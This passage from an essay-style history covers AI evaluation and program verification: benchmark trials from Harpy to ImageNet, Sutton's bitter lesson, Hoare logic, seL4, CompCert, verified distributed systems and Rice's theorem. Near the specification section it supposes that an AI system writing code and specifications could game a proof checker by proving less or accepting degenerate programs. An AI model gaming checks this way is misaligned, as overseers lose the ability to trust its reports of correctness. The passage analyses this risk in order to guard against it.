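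The scruffies met their own standard, demonstrated performance, less often than the neats did. Among papers that described a task with repeated trials, 31 of 34 model-centred ones demonstrated performance, but only 8 of 22 system-centred ones did. Cohen had expected the opposite. His explanation was that it is easier to show an algorithm working on an abstract puzzle than a whole system working on a realistic task.

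Nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the papers the same way, and Cohen admitted that some of the criteria were very subjective. A few errors would not reverse a ratio of nearly three to one between models and systems. They would matter more to the percentages for system-centred papers, since one rests on eight papers and another on four. The survey also covers a single conference with tight page limits, which may have kept longer experimental work away.

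Even so, the count makes it hard to date the defeat of formal methods to the 1980s. The Meaningness web essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* dates the collapse of symbolic AI to around 1990 and attributes it to theories that failed once people tested them. Cohen's figures support the complaint about testing but not the date, if "collapse" means that researchers had stopped publishing formal work.

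Cohen wanted researchers to build models and systems together, and one obstacle he discussed bears on the succession reading. System builders complained that theory arrived too late to help them. A probabilistic account of the "certainty factors" in MYCIN, a medical expert system, appeared roughly a decade after the program. Researchers also defined the exact meaning of the operators in STRIPS, an early planning system, only after years of use. Theory did follow practice in these cases, but the builders had to choose their designs without it.

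Cohen was sceptical of the standard tests, or benchmarks, that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was then introducing into some of its programmes as a remedy. He thought AI lacked experiments because it lacked hypotheses, so benchmarks would mostly produce more demonstrations. He allowed that they might push researchers to find out why their systems did badly, and in language research they did much more than that.

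### Language research after 1988

Later studies used software to count far more papers than one person could read. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, examined the archive of computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. The archive held about 12,500 papers, and the trends cover 1978 to 2006. A topic model treats each paper as a bag of words drawn from a mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of words with a probability attached to each. The strength of topic z in year y is its average share of that year's papers:

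p̂(z|y) = (1/C) Σ p̂(z|d)

where the sum runs over the C papers d written in year y.

Probabilistic models began to rise in about 1988. In the same archive, research on meaning and understanding fell steeply from 1978 until about 2001, when it levelled off. In this field, statistical methods displaced both the neats' formal semantics, with its logical forms and quantifiers, and the scruffies' work on story understanding, the speciality of Schank's group at Yale. Hall and colleagues labelled one of their topics "Yale School Semantics".

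The same study suggests that some of the newcomers came from speech recognition. Of the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the probabilistic and classification topics, six were about speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition, including groups at IBM and AT&T. Speech recognition was historically part of electrical engineering, which had used statistics for much longer.

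Counts like these depend on what the archive contains. Speech recognition appears to surge between 1989 and 1994 and then decline, but the archive includes papers from a DARPA workshop on speech and language that ran in those same years. Part of the surge therefore reflects where speech researchers published rather than what they were working on.

In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) followed roughly 11,000 authors, instead of topics, through a similar archive. They grouped the years from 1980 to 2008 by which pairs of topics shared authors. The years 1989 to 1994 formed a distinct period, dominated by government evaluations. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs filled in templates about events described in texts, and only research groups that took part in the test could attend. In another series of evaluations, people asked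 a computer about flights and fares, and DARPA measured how well the computer understood them.

Anderson and colleagues found that these evaluations brought new researchers into the field and linked its early topics to the later probabilistic ones. The finding fits Newell's warning, quoted earlier, against treating a public dispute as the cause of a change, since money and conditions of entry also moved people. The study shows that many researchers took part in the evaluations before moving to probabilistic work, but it can't show that they would have stayed with grammar and logic if DARPA had not paid for the tests.

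Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) made the broadest count for neural networks in *Neurons spike back*. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, in February 2018 and found 106,278 publications that used the vocabulary of neural networks and 65,522 that used the vocabulary of symbolic AI. They also mapped which authors were cited together in papers that mention "artificial intelligence", and the 100 most cited fell into two tight clusters.

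The totals are little help in comparing neats with scruffies, though, because the search terms don't separate the two. The symbolic list includes "theorem prover" and "nonmonotonic reasoning", which are clearly neat, but also "expert system", which covers many of the ad hoc rule collections described above. Neither list includes hidden Markov models or Bayesian networks, the mathematically tidy statistical methods of the 1990s. Cardon and colleagues were studying a different rivalry, between programs that manipulate symbols and programs that learn from examples. Their count shows that learning won a large share of the literature, but not whether that work was neat.

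### Harpy, Hearsay-II and the first speech trial

DARPA had funded an earlier contest in speech understanding, a five-year programme that began in 1971. Under the target drafted by a committee that Newell chaired, a system had to understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificially restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences.

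Two of the systems came from Carnegie Mellon University. Hearsay-II used separate modules to propose syllables, words and phrases. Each module posted its hypotheses on a shared "blackboard", where others could build on them or contradict them. Harpy had a much more uniform design. Its builders compiled the permitted sentences, the pronunciations of the words and the effects of neighbouring sounds on each other into a single network of about 15,000 states. To recognise a sentence, the program looked for the path through the network that best matched the sound, keeping only the most promising partial paths at each step.

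Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, published a review of the results in 1977:

| System | Sentences understood | Test sentences | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 95% | 184 | 5 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 91% | 22 | 1 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 44% | 124 | 3 |
| System Development Corporation | 24% | 54 | 1 |

Harpy scored 95%, and Hearsay-II would have matched it by understanding one more of its 22 sentences. That is too small a difference to show that Harpy's brute search beat Hearsay-II's clever organisation, although people remember the contest that way. Harpy's real advantages were that it met the target with five speakers and needed about a third as much computation per second of speech.

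The comparison with the other two systems is weaker still, because they had different tasks. At a typical point in a sentence, Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 next words, while HWIM's allowed nearly 200. These tests can't show whether a score of 44% on the harder task reflects a better recogniser than 95% on the easier one.

Harpy is also hard to classify as neat or scruffy. It used a single representation, which was neat, and it descended from Dragon, a program that James Baker had built at Carnegie Mellon on an explicit probabilistic model of speech. But people had written Harpy's grammar and pronunciations by hand, and it took a scruffy shortcut in its search, discarding unpromising paths at the risk of losing the right answer.

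### How a shared test settles a dispute

DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s and corrected the earlier design fault. Every group now received the same training recordings. A federal standards agency, today called NIST, held back other recordings for testing and scored all the systems by the same rules.

The arrangement removes several ways to avoid losing. The builders cannot pick examples that suit their program, because somebody else picks them. They cannot adjust the program to the test sentences, because they have not seen them. Nor can they explain away failures as unimportant after the fact, since everybody agreed in advance on what would count. If the test contains n independent examples and a system gets a fraction e of them wrong, the standard error of that fraction is roughly

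√(e(1 − e)/n)

so everyone can also work out whether a lead is larger than luck would produce. With Hearsay-II's 22 sentences the formula gives about six percentage points, more than the whole gap between it and Harpy.

Hidden Markov models prospered under these rules. Such a model treats speech as the audible trace of a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of a sound within a word. To recognise an utterance a, the program looks for the word sequence w that maximises

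P(w) × P(a|w)

where P(w) is the probability that someone would say those words, and P(a|w) is the probability that the words would sound like that. Training estimates both from examples, so nobody has to write rules about vowels. In the late 1980s Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built SPHINX on this principle. On a shared task with a vocabulary of 997 words, it got 96% of words right under its tightest grammar and 71% with no grammar, for speakers it had never heard before.

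One program's scores ranged from 71% to 96%, which shows how little a score means without its conditions. When the conditions were fixed, however, a rival group could try to do better on the same data, and a change that lowered the error rate spread quickly. McDermott and his critics had no shared task of this kind.

Cohen objected that a shared test doesn't show why a system does well. Good results also won't persuade anyone who thinks the task is the wrong one. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in American Scientist, quotes Minsky's complaint that AI had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", a criticism that no error rate in speech recognition could have answered.

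### Translation, where the referees disagreed

IBM's speech group applied the same formula to translation. In a 1990 paper, Peter Brown and colleagues proposed treating a French sentence f as a garbled English one and searching for the English sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(f|e). They used no grammar rules written by linguists, and estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. For the trial, they restricted the vocabulary to 1,000 common English words and trained on 117,000 pairs of sentences.

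They then tested it on 73 new French sentences. They themselves judged 48% of the translations acceptable, including some that expressed a legitimate but different meaning from the official version. This was a striking result for a program with no grammar, but no rule-based system translated the same sentences, so the test could not show which approach was better.

A comparison came soon afterwards. In DARPA's evaluations of 1992 and 1993, IBM's system, Candide, faced Systran, a commercial translator whose rules people had written and refined over more than two decades. Judges scored the output from 0 to 1 for fluency, meaning how well it read as English, and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original content survived. The IBM group reported the 1993 scores in its own account of Candide:

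| | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Candide (statistical) | 0.580 | 0.670 |
| Systran (hand-written rules) | 0.540 | 0.743 |

Candide wrote better English, and Systran preserved more of the meaning. Both had improved since the previous year, with Candide improving faster in adequacy. A forecaster could have bet on Candide, the newcomer, for that reason, but the test did not settle which approach was better. That depended on whether the reader cared more about style or content. Someone reading a translated drug label with safety in mind would have chosen Systran.

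The scores were no longer close by 2005, when Google's statistical system scored 0.51 and Systran 0.11 in NIST's evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. The scores came from BLEU, an automatic measure that counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with human translations. Part of the gap came from the measure, because statistical systems trained on human translations tend to reuse their phrasing, which BLEU rewards. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that BLEU could rank a rule-based translator well below statistical systems that human judges considered no better. The size of the statistical systems' lead is therefore in doubt, but not the lead itself, since developers later abandoned hand-written rules for nearly all large translation services.

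### ImageNet 2012

The results of the vision contest were much harder to dispute. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled by people. For the 2012 challenge, the organisers supplied about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories ranging from household objects to dog breeds. Entrants then labelled 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

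Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with eight layers of adjustable weights and about 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. It took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. Their winning entry averaged several such networks and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. Some of the Toronto networks had trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but without those networks the error rate was still 16.4%.

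With 100,000 test pictures, the standard error of each score was between 0.1 and 0.15 percentage points. The lead of nearly 11 points was therefore about 60 times what chance would typically produce. Most leading entries in the following years were deep networks, and by 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%.

The Tokyo entry that lost in 2012 also learned from the labelled photographs rather than relying on logic, but it first converted each picture into measurements that people had designed. Among these were Fisher vectors, which are defined using a probabilistic model of small image patches. By the standards of the 1970s that is a neat construction, and it lost to a network whose measurements were learned in training and had no such derivation. Of all the trials, this one comes closest to a defeat of principled design by a method that had only its results to support it.

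None of these contests included a program of the kind McCarthy wanted, which would reason about everyday life from axioms. Including one would have been difficult because a shared test needs a task with answers that people can mark. Logicism therefore never lost such a contest, although it had internal difficulties and lost researchers and money to methods that won them.

### One textbook, two verdicts

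The trials help to explain why the footnotes in Russell and Norvig's textbook, mentioned earlier, went from a "victory of the neats" to a possible resurgence of the scruffies in the fourth edition, of 2020. The first footnote appeared in the first edition, in 1995, attached to a passage about a "sea change" in AI, though histories often date it to the second edition, of 2003. The second edition changed "sea change" to "revolution" and slightly reworded the note, which still described a victory of the neats.

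In both editions they attributed the verdict to "some" people and added that both approaches mattered. They also wondered whether a new scruffy idea would disturb the new stability.

In 2003, Russell and Norvig used the hidden Markov model as their main example of neat success. They said it had won because it rested on rigorous mathematics and because its builders trained it on large amounts of real speech. The second reason has nothing to do with neatness as the disputants of the 1970s understood it. Russell and Norvig also listed neural networks as part of the same rigorous trend, because researchers had learned to compare them fairly with statistical methods. In 2020, they used much larger neural networks as their example of scruffiness.

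The reversal makes sense if training on data, judged by shared tests, was the successful approach throughout. In the 1990s the methods that trained best happened to have tidy theories, so the neats could take the credit, but by 2012 the best methods lacked such theories. If so, the textbook's two notes reflect changes in how much theory accompanied the most successful methods, and neither is good evidence that formal methods work better or worse as systems grow.

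### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial and reward), gave the most influential general account of these results in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay of March 2019. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have, in the long run, far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep scaling with computing power.

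Sutton describes a recurring sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their knowledge of a domain into a program, which helps at once and is satisfying. Over a longer period progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use more computation. Meanwhile computation becomes cheaper, and someone overtakes the experts with a simpler program that uses far more of it. The lesson is bitter because the experts had put their own understanding into the programs that lost.

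The history of speech recognition supports Sutton's argument less clearly than his essay suggests. He presents the 1970s competition as a win for statistical methods based on hidden Markov models over methods based on human knowledge. Harpy's network did derive from a statistical predecessor, and the system relied on search, but its vocabulary and grammar encoded ordinary human knowledge. Trained statistical models did not clearly win until the 1980s.

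Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied within a week with an essay called "A Better Lesson". Brooks pointed out that the winning systems still relied on human ingenuity, though in a different part of their design. For example, AlexNet's convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object's position doesn't change what it is. People had also assembled and labelled the training pictures. Brooks doubted that ever larger computations would stay affordable, since the cost of computing was falling more slowly than before.

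Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made a narrower objection. Learning from data works best where data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. Go meets both conditions because a program can generate as many games as needed under rules that never change. A self-driving car will sometimes meet situations that were not in its training data. Welling argued that a built-in model of how the world works can help the car extrapolate to them.

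Brooks's point about affordability has held up poorly, since developers have kept spending far more on computation and getting better systems. The other objections stand, and they limit what the lesson implies for proof. Sutton compared ways to make a program capable, whereas a specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. No amount of computation will discover that a hospital objects to an outcome unless somebody supplies the objection in some form. The lesson may even favour one sort of verification, because checking a system against a specification is largely search, one of the two methods Sutton expected to benefit from cheaper computing. It is much less encouraging for proofs that need an expert to describe every part of the system by hand.

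### Averages and worst cases

Every trial in this history scored average performance. If D is the source from which the organisers drew their test examples, and ℓ(x) is 1 when the system gets example x wrong and 0 when it gets it right, then the contests estimated

the average of ℓ(x) for x drawn from D

whereas someone who wants to rule out a failure needs to know

the maximum of ℓ(x) over every x in X

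where X is again the set of cases covered. The average can be tiny while the maximum is 1. A network that failed on one picture in ten million, and always on the same kind of picture, would almost certainly lose nothing in a test of 100,000.

AI researchers had good reasons to prefer average-case results. Although worst-case results were very common at AAAI-90, Cohen's survey did not count them as predictions, because they don't show how often the worst case arises or how a program usually behaves. One AAAI-90 paper he quotes describes an algorithm that takes exponential time in the worst case but "often gives good results". That may be enough for someone choosing a program to schedule deliveries, but not when an adversary is looking for the exception or a harm must not happen even once.

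In December 2013, about a year after AlexNet's contest victory, Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues reported that they could take a photograph the network labelled correctly and compute a change, too slight for a person to notice, that made it give a wrong label. The network labelled every picture in one altered set, which included a school bus and a dog, as an ostrich. Random photographs would almost never contain such a change, so the contest score was accurate but did not reveal this failure.

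## Proofs about ordinary software, 1969 to 2026

Ordinary programs also fail in ways that tests miss, and since the 1960s some computer scientists have tried to rule out such failures by proving programs correct. Their work is the closest precedent for proving a learned system safe, because it concerns systems that people built and used rather than theories of thought.

### Hoare's exact science

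In 1969 Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, called programming "an exact science", since anyone could in principle deduce everything a program would do from its text. Hoare, then at Queen's University Belfast, wrote

P{Q}R

for the statement that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. His worked example divides a whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. It leaves a quotient q and a remainder r:

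r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with r = 17 and q = 0 and takes 5 from r three times, which leaves r = 2 and q = 3. Hoare proved that for any x and y, when the program finishes,

x = r + y × q and r < y

The equation is true at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass through the loop keeps it true because

(r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q

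and the loop ends only when r is smaller than y. A few lines of algebra cover every pair of numbers, which no set of tests could do.

The algebra doesn't show that the program finishes. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, and the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end. Hoare pointed out this limit himself.

Hoare thought the proof techniques of 1969 were too weak for wide use, but expected the rising cost of errors to make proofs worth the effort eventually. Once people had proved the program, the hardware design and the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) correct, he thought only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the program's results. This required a rigorous description of what the user intended.

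McCarthy (1985) similarly hoped that people would debug proofs instead of programs, because a proof can be corrected until no errors remain, while successful test runs almost never establish that a program is correct.

### Two attacks on the idea

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that proofs do not work this way even in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it and use the result. Many published proofs turn out to be wrong. In 1945 Hans Rademacher mistakenly thought he had settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the news reached *Time* magazine. De Millo and colleagues argued that such errors are corrected by other mathematicians rather than by formal logic. They argued that nobody would read a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line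 program, so nobody would have good grounds to believe it. They doubted that a computer could help, and predicted that its message about a real program "will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

They raised separate objections about specifications. People's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so the translation from one to the other has to be informal at some point. Real specifications change daily and can be as large as the systems they describe. The payroll of the French railways, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Programmers also revise the program and the specification in light of each other, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that either is right.

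The paper delighted some practitioners. Pomerantz, a manager at a services company, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that it was the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since joining its publisher in 1973, and that it showed him why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who also sent a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later complained that the paper had contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering with a view that only the most naive advocates of verification held, though he added that there were unfortunately quite a few of them.

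The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but can know how programs behave on physical machines only from experience. He concluded that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform. In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that anyone in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's own account, not a straw man.

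The logician Jon Barwise thought that both sides had a point. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, he traced the trouble to a habit of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. As in all applied mathematics, a theorem about the model holds for the machine only as far as the model fits. Barwise thought that models of computers fit unusually well because people design the machines and understand them.

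McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to both attacks, drew the distinction that matters most for AI. A program that helps an airport control tower land planes can have two kinds of specification. The first covers only the program's inputs, outputs and stored data, such as a requirement that it never clear a plane to land until it has a signal that the last one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this requirement is purely a matter of mathematics. The second is that the planes land safely. Proving this requires assumptions about the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots and the absence of planes that are not using the system.

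Only the requirement about safe landings needs a world model. Fetzer's argument has little force against the rule about clearances, since computers very rarely fail to follow their instructions. Its force against the requirement about safe landings depends on how well anyone can model pilots. The stop-sign and self-driving-car examples differ in the same way.

Decades later, Paulson (2025) wrote in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing. McCarthy came close to this position in his draft, which gives the goal of program verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases".

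### Why software worked anyway

By the 1990s almost no commercial software had been proved correct, yet it worked better than people had feared. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, cited an analysis that attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers but only about ten to errors in software. He credited the reliability to strict management, rigorous testing, years of fixing products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Telephone exchanges, for example, ran programs that checked for implausible data and reset it to safe values. These checks had lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months.

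Hoare compared software errors to two populations of mosquitoes, one that bites at once and another that hardly ever bites. If users of a mature system find 100 new errors a year, and the conditions for each would arise about once in 5,000 years, the system contains roughly 100 × 5,000, or half a million, such errors. It is still reliable because people use it in much the same ways every day.

That argument is about averages, and it fails when somebody deliberately looks for the rare cases. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled that hackers, rather than the fatal accident people had long expected, persuaded managers to take up verification. They did so by exploiting errors that no reasonable testing strategy could have removed.

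In 2009 Hoare also said that his "basic mistake" had been to set proof against testing. He had not realised that testing works mainly through its effect on programmers, because it drives error-prone ones, himself included, out of the profession. This explanation does not apply well to learned systems, because no programmer writes their parameters. Hoare had also warned in 1996 that programmers short of time may adapt a program to its tests rather than to the rest of its specification, and training can do the same to a network.

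### What the proofs achieved

In 2009 Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, finished a proof about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the machine, so an error in it can undermine every program that runs on top. The group put the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and none of the assembly. It was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line it covered, and a computer checked all of it.

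The whole project took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2009), presenting the group's results, attributed 12 of these to the proof itself, 10 to general tools and theories, and two to the design. The first version of the C code took two weeks. Heiser estimated that a similar proof would take six person-years the next time, compared with four to six to build such a kernel by ordinary methods.

The slides also list the errors that the group found:

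| How the group found them | Where they were | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | – | 16 |
| Verification | C code | 160 |
| Verification | Design | about 150 |
| Verification | Specification | about 150 |

About a third of the errors that verification exposed were in the specification. The group found them because it could not complete the proof while the specification and the design disagreed. If the specification, the design and the code had all contained the same mistake, the proof would still have succeeded.

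In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proofs to the kernel's binary code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler, and to its control over which programs may use which resources. The kernel still needs tests. Paulson learned from Gerwin Klein that the team tests the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what people intended, which is really a test of the specification.

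CompCert, a C compiler, allowed something close to a controlled trial. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program allows. The proofs took eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post by the makers of Dafny, another verification tool. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, ran them through many compilers and looked for differences in the results. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

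CompCert also had errors at first, but they were in parts that nobody had proved correct. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested its latest development version for six years of processor time without finding any wrong code, a result they reported for no other compiler. Lipton (2019), who had co-written the 1979 attack, reproduced their passage on his blog in *a clever way to find compiler bugs*.

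The result is strong evidence because every compiler was tested with the same generator. But compilers are a favourable case for proof. A compiler has an unusually good specification because the program it translates already defines what the output should do.

DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, built verified software for quadcopters, cars and an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird. In 2015 DARPA had professional hackers spend six weeks trying to take over the helicopter. They started with access to one part of its computer system but could not get from there to the flight controls. Their failure does not prove that no attack exists, although they had more access than a real enemy could expect.

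The engineers kept the helicopter's unproved software in a separate compartment and relied on seL4 to confine it. seL4's isolation proof would still hold if the compartment contained a neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on how the software inside behaves. This is the best evidence so far for the division-of-labour reading, and ARIA, a British research agency, cites HACMS as a precedent for its work on AI. But if the network's job is to steer, isolation can't stop it from steering badly, because the flight controls have to accept its output.

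### Where the remaining faults were

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that already had proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and must stay consistent when messages are lost or machines crash. In more than eight months of reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs.

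| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, the rules by which the computers agree | 0 | – |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool that could approve an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A user could hide extra commands inside one request |

The protocols are the hardest part to get right, and even mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs were effective there. The faults were in the few hundred lines where verified code met everything else, and they came from false assumptions about the surroundings. For example, Verdi's code relied on a request always arriving in one piece. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components and no bugs in its shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the system.

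One of the shim-layer bugs involved code that a tool had generated from the proved part of Verdi. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function followed its specification, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The most instructive case was an omission in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to discard duplicate messages. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, and a bank's server must not pay out twice as a result. IronFleet's server did discard duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this protection off, the altered server still passed verification. The developers agreed with them about the mathematics but not about what users were entitled to expect. They replied that they had known about the omission and had never counted this guarantee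 as part of the property they proved.

The study covered three research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give reliable proportions. It also excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware. Still, its findings about where to look for bugs are consistent with the seL4 figures and the CompCert tests.

A different problem arises when people prove a design correct and then write the program separately, because the proof doesn't cover the program. Verdi's protocol, Raft, has many commercial implementations, and Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* argues that they are only as sound as their programmers' assumptions, whatever anyone has proved about the protocol. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells testing, but the claim is correct.

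De Millo and colleagues wrote of the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system able to do a real-world task, and Birnbaum relied on similar arguments in 1991. The record has shown that they were wrong about this, which counts against a general form of the displacement reading. Their objections about specifications have held up much better.

The dates favour the succession reading, since the world ran on unproved software for the 40 years between Hoare's paper and the seL4 proof. The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, though, because the seL4 and CompCert teams designed their systems to make proofs possible, whereas developers choose a network's design for its performance.

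### The fall in the cost of proving

Proofs remained rare because they were laborious to write and because it was difficult to state the right property to prove. For decades the labour was so great that it hid the second problem. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues still reported considerable disagreement in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) about whether proofs could spread beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects.

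Language models have since done much of this work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early trial by the verification company Galois, found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person as its "project manager". Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) forecast that AI would bring verification into ordinary software development. He argued that it doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

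In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after first patching bugs in some of them. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic compared this with seL4, which it said took 20 person-years to verify.

The seL4 proof covers what the kernel's functions do, while one of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, on any input up to a set size. This is useful because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it does not show that the library gives right answers. It also avoids the hard part of specification, because "no memory errors" means the same for every library, whatever its purpose. On the other hand, these libraries already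 existed, so the proofs did not depend on a team that had designed the software with proof in mind.

Mathematics provides a more extreme example of what AI can now prove. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, which is 85 times as many lines as the seL4 proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,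 November 2026).

De Millo and colleagues had assumed that people could accept an unreadable proof only on blind faith. That was reasonable when only other mathematicians could check an argument like Rademacher's. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of 2026 within a day, long before anyone could have read it. Mathematicians did not need the shorter version to know that the hypothesis is true, though it may help them understand why.

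They could rely on the checker because they already agreed on what the theorem said. Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture in 1859, it fits in a sentence, and generations of mathematicians have worked with it. Software seldom has such a short, familiar statement of what it should do. The top-level specification of seL4 alone has about 4,900 lines.

### Why the specification still needs trust

A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows by a fixed rule. It rejects invalid steps even if the author is careless or dishonest, so readers need to trust the checker but not the author. The checker can be a small program that experts examine closely. Running a second checker is a sensible precaution, because Fonseca and colleagues found two faults that could lead IronFleet's tools to approve incorrect programs.

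No such procedure exists for the specification, because there is nothing formal to check it against. If there were, somebody would have to vouch for that instead. Hoare's division program shows how much can go wrong in a single line. He required that, at the end,

x = r + y × q and r < y

The following program also meets the requirement:

x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0

The program finishes with 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 < 1, which satisfies Hoare's formula, so a checker would be right to accept a proof that it is correct. But the program overwrites the two numbers it was supposed to divide instead of dividing them, which the formula does not forbid. Hoare had called the formula necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A specification can rule out such programs by also requiring x and y to keep their starting values.

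No programmer who wanted to divide two numbers would write this program. People usually write code with its purpose in mind, so their good sense fills gaps in the specification. IronFleet, for example, discards duplicate messages without a formal requirement to do so. An AI system that tries programs until one passes the checker may give no such protection. A weak specification is therefore more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce and the same system writes the code. The danger grows if the system also writes the specification, because proving less is an easy way to get a proof accepted.

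Models' ability to write specifications can be partly measured. In *VERINA*, Zhe Ye and colleagues (2025) gave language models 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model wrote an accurate specification for about half of them and a successful proof for fewer than one in twenty. Proofs were much harder than specifications then, but the 2026 results suggest this is no longer true. The specification score makes models look more useful for new systems than they are, because each task came with a correct specification for comparison, which a team building a new system would not have.

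McCarthy's remedy in 1989 was to specify the same thing in more than one way and look for conflicts. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages the program, for instance by deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, either the statement did nothing useful or the specification is incomplete. The tool would have caught the omission in IronFleet, because the server had code for discarding duplicates that the tool could delete. It cannot find a requirement missing from both the program and the specification.

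## Theorems on what can and cannot be verified

Even if the specification is right, someone still has to establish whether the system meets it, and mathematicians have proved several limits on any procedure for doing so. How much these theorems settle about provable alignment depends on each one's assumptions about the system and the people who built it, though critics sometimes cite them as if they settled the matter entirely.

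### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do. The theorem concerns what a program does when it runs, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a backup, even though it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "delete".

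To see why, suppose that a checker always answers the question about the backup correctly. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate T on input I, with no access to the backup.
2. Delete the backup.

The new program reaches step 2 only if T finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T finishes on I. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

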